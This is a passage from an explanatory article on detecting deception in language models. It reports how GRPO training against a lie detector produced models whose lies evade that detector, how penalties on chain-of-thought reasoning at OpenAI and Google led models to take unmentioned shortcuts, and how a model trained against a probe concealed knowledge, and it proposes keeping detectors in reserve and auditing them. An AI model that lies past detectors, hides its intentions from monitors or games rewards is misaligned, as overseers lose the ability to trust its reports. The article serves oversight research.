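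Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these choices by two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second model, which has learned the reviewers' preferences, scores them. The model being trained can therefore discover which lies succeed. In DPO, the model learns only from the existing pairs of answers and never tries out its own. The table shows three of the resulting models.

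| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to more than 85 per cent once the detector's sensitivity fell below roughly 70 to 75 per cent, and nearly all of these lies passed the detector used in training. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic sensitivities.

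The abrupt rise shows how much the models adapted. In Baum's terms, g is 1 point here and c is 3, because detection turns a score of 2 into −1. If a model lied without regard to the detector, lying would raise its average score only if the detector caught less than a third of lies. Yet the GRPO models lied most of the time even with detectors that had caught two thirds of the lies in the data. Their own lies were the kind the detectors missed. Sensitivity measured before training is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will catch the lies a model tells afterwards.

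Apart from a sensitive detector and limited exploration, closeness to the original model also favoured honesty. GRPO maximises

return = reward − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as β increased. At values below 0.05, about 90 per cent of answers were lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent, β mattered much less.

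Staying close to the original model does not guarantee honesty, though. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that the same kind of penalty had a worse effect in experiments with open models, where the model learned to exploit flaws in its tests while its written reasoning described solving the problem properly. Cundy and Gleave also point out that developers of current reasoning models use increasingly small values of β, so the protection may be impractical for the most capable systems.

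Monitoring and training call for different thresholds. In these experiments, the detector had a sensitivity of about 68 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 91 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. A company monitoring for rare deception wants the stricter threshold to limit false alarms, but using the detector in training at that threshold produced deceptive models.

The trained models in this study evaded the detector by changing what they wrote, because the detector read the original model's activations as it processed each answer, not those of the model in training. Most of their lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but would also have produced more false positives.

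Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset, simulated reviewers and models of at most 8 billion parameters that their developer had already trained to be honest. They found no clear trend with size. Larger models allow more accurate detectors, but they may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. The exact point at which training produces deception instead of honesty will probably differ in other settings. The experiment still shows that the same procedure can produce an honest model or a deceptive one, and that the developer can't tell which from the detector used in training.

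### An accidental penalty at Google

The same problem arises when monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes adding a monitor of that reasoning to the reward, to discourage models from taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. This produced more capable and better-behaved agents under light training, but with heavier training the models learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning.

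Google did something similar by accident. In October 2026, alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company disclosed that a penalty for shortcuts had reached a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any product. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

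If the 26 per cent means a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the drop, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

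The accident also matters for probes, because Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al. relied on written reasoning to establish which statements were lies. A developer who penalises what a model writes in its reasoning may no longer be able to use that reasoning to monitor the model or to check the other detectors.

### When wrong answers reveal knowledge

Dingeto found that training a model against the recognition probe lowered the probe's reading to 0.34, close to the 0.31 for questions whose answers the model did not know. Yet the model chose the right option on only 11 per cent of the questions whose answers it was concealing, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. To be wrong that often, it had to use information about which option was correct.

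Psychologists look for the same pattern in people when they use the symptom validity test, which was developed to detect faked illness. When a suspect denies knowing the details of a crime, the examiner asks them to guess. Someone who doesn't know the details will be right about as often as chance predicts, while a guilty person who avoids the true details will be right less often. People who know the true answer find it hard to make their guesses look random. Ben-Shakhar reports that combining the test with bodily measures improved detection in two studies.

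The binomial formula also gives the strength of the evidence when a model gets unusually few answers right. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random has about a 0.04 per cent chance of getting 11 or fewer right. Shorter tests provide much weaker evidence, since a model guessing on ten such questions would score zero about 6 per cent of the time. In a police test with six questions and five alternatives for each, an uninformed suspect would miss every true detail about one time in four.

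A low score can also have an innocent cause. If the wrong options are tempting, a model with a common misconception will score below chance without hiding anything, as Gemma might on several questions like the one about the Volvo B58. A faulty answer key can have the same effect. The tester should compare the score with that of an earlier copy of the model, or of other models that do not know the subject. A misconception is unlikely to explain the low score in Dingeto's experiment, because the same model answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

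On a symptom validity test, a score far below chance is evidence that the subject has the knowledge, but a score at chance is not evidence that the subject lacks it. Training could also defeat the test, which worked here because the training had not changed the pattern of answers.

### Keeping some detectors in reserve

The strictest response to these results is never to train on anything used to detect misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that a developer who breaks this rule loses the ability to see what the model is doing where it matters most. Cundy and Gleave are more permissive. They consider training with a lie detector safest when it catches more than 90 per cent of lies, the training limits exploration, and the model stays close to a trusted, honest original. But they also recommend a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling, so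 both positions call for keeping at least one detector out of training.

A reserved detector should rely on a different kind of evidence from the one used during development. In Dingeto's experiment, three other probes that read the same activations failed along with the original, while the pattern of wrong answers remained visible. A developer might use an activation probe during development and reserve either a comparison of the model's statements with a record of its actions or a set of planted facts that the training team has never seen.

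Selection can make a detector less informative even when the detector is kept out of the reward. If a reserved detector flags a model and the developer retrains until the flag disappears, the detector has helped to choose the model, and a pass is weaker evidence that the model isn't concealing knowledge. The developer should instead look for the cause of the flag, correct it, and check the new version with a detector that has not yet influenced the model's development. Developers therefore need several detectors in reserve and should use them sparingly.

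None of this works unless the company records what each detector has influenced. The record should cover the rewards, the labels, the filtering of training data, the choice between versions and the decision to stop training. Some of these influences are easy to overlook. Cundy and Gleave note that showing human labellers a "deception alarm" has the same effect as their experiment, even if the labellers make every decision themselves. Google's penalty shows that a signal can also reach part of training unintentionally, so the record should describe what the software did as well as what the developers intended.

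The developer should also save a copy of the model from before any detector influenced it, and give the saved and current models the same items. A sharp fall in recognition on questions the current model can still answer under some other condition suggests that the measurement has failed. Whole distributions of scores are more informative here than counts of flags. The deceptive models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment produced few flags, but their scores clustered in a range where neither truthful nor deceptive answers in the original data usually fell.

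Developers can also compare two detectors over time. Suppose that one detector is used in the reward and another is kept out of it, and that both flag 10 per cent of a model's answers before training. After training, the first flags 1 per cent and the second still flags 10 per cent. If the model had become more honest, both figures should have fallen, so the result suggests that the model has adapted to the first detector. A similar fall in both figures would be more reassuring, provided that the two detectors do not miss the same kinds of concealment.

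These checks need questions that weren't used to fit the detector. Dingeto reported that a fixed version of the recognition probe still worked on the model trained against it, but later retracted the claim. The probe's reading was 0.68 when the check reused questions from the fitting, but 0.37 on separate ones.

Claims based on any detector should be limited, as Dingeto's are, to models that nobody has trained to evade it. An auditor who finds no sign of concealment should state which detector produced the result, whether that detector influenced the training or choice of model, and whether it still worked on knowledge the model had no reason to hide. An outside auditor usually has to rely on the developer to know about the training. If the developer can't supply that information, the auditor can publish the reading but should not present it as evidence that the model is concealing nothing.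 The auditor's statement also applies only to the copy tested, since further training can change what the detector reads.
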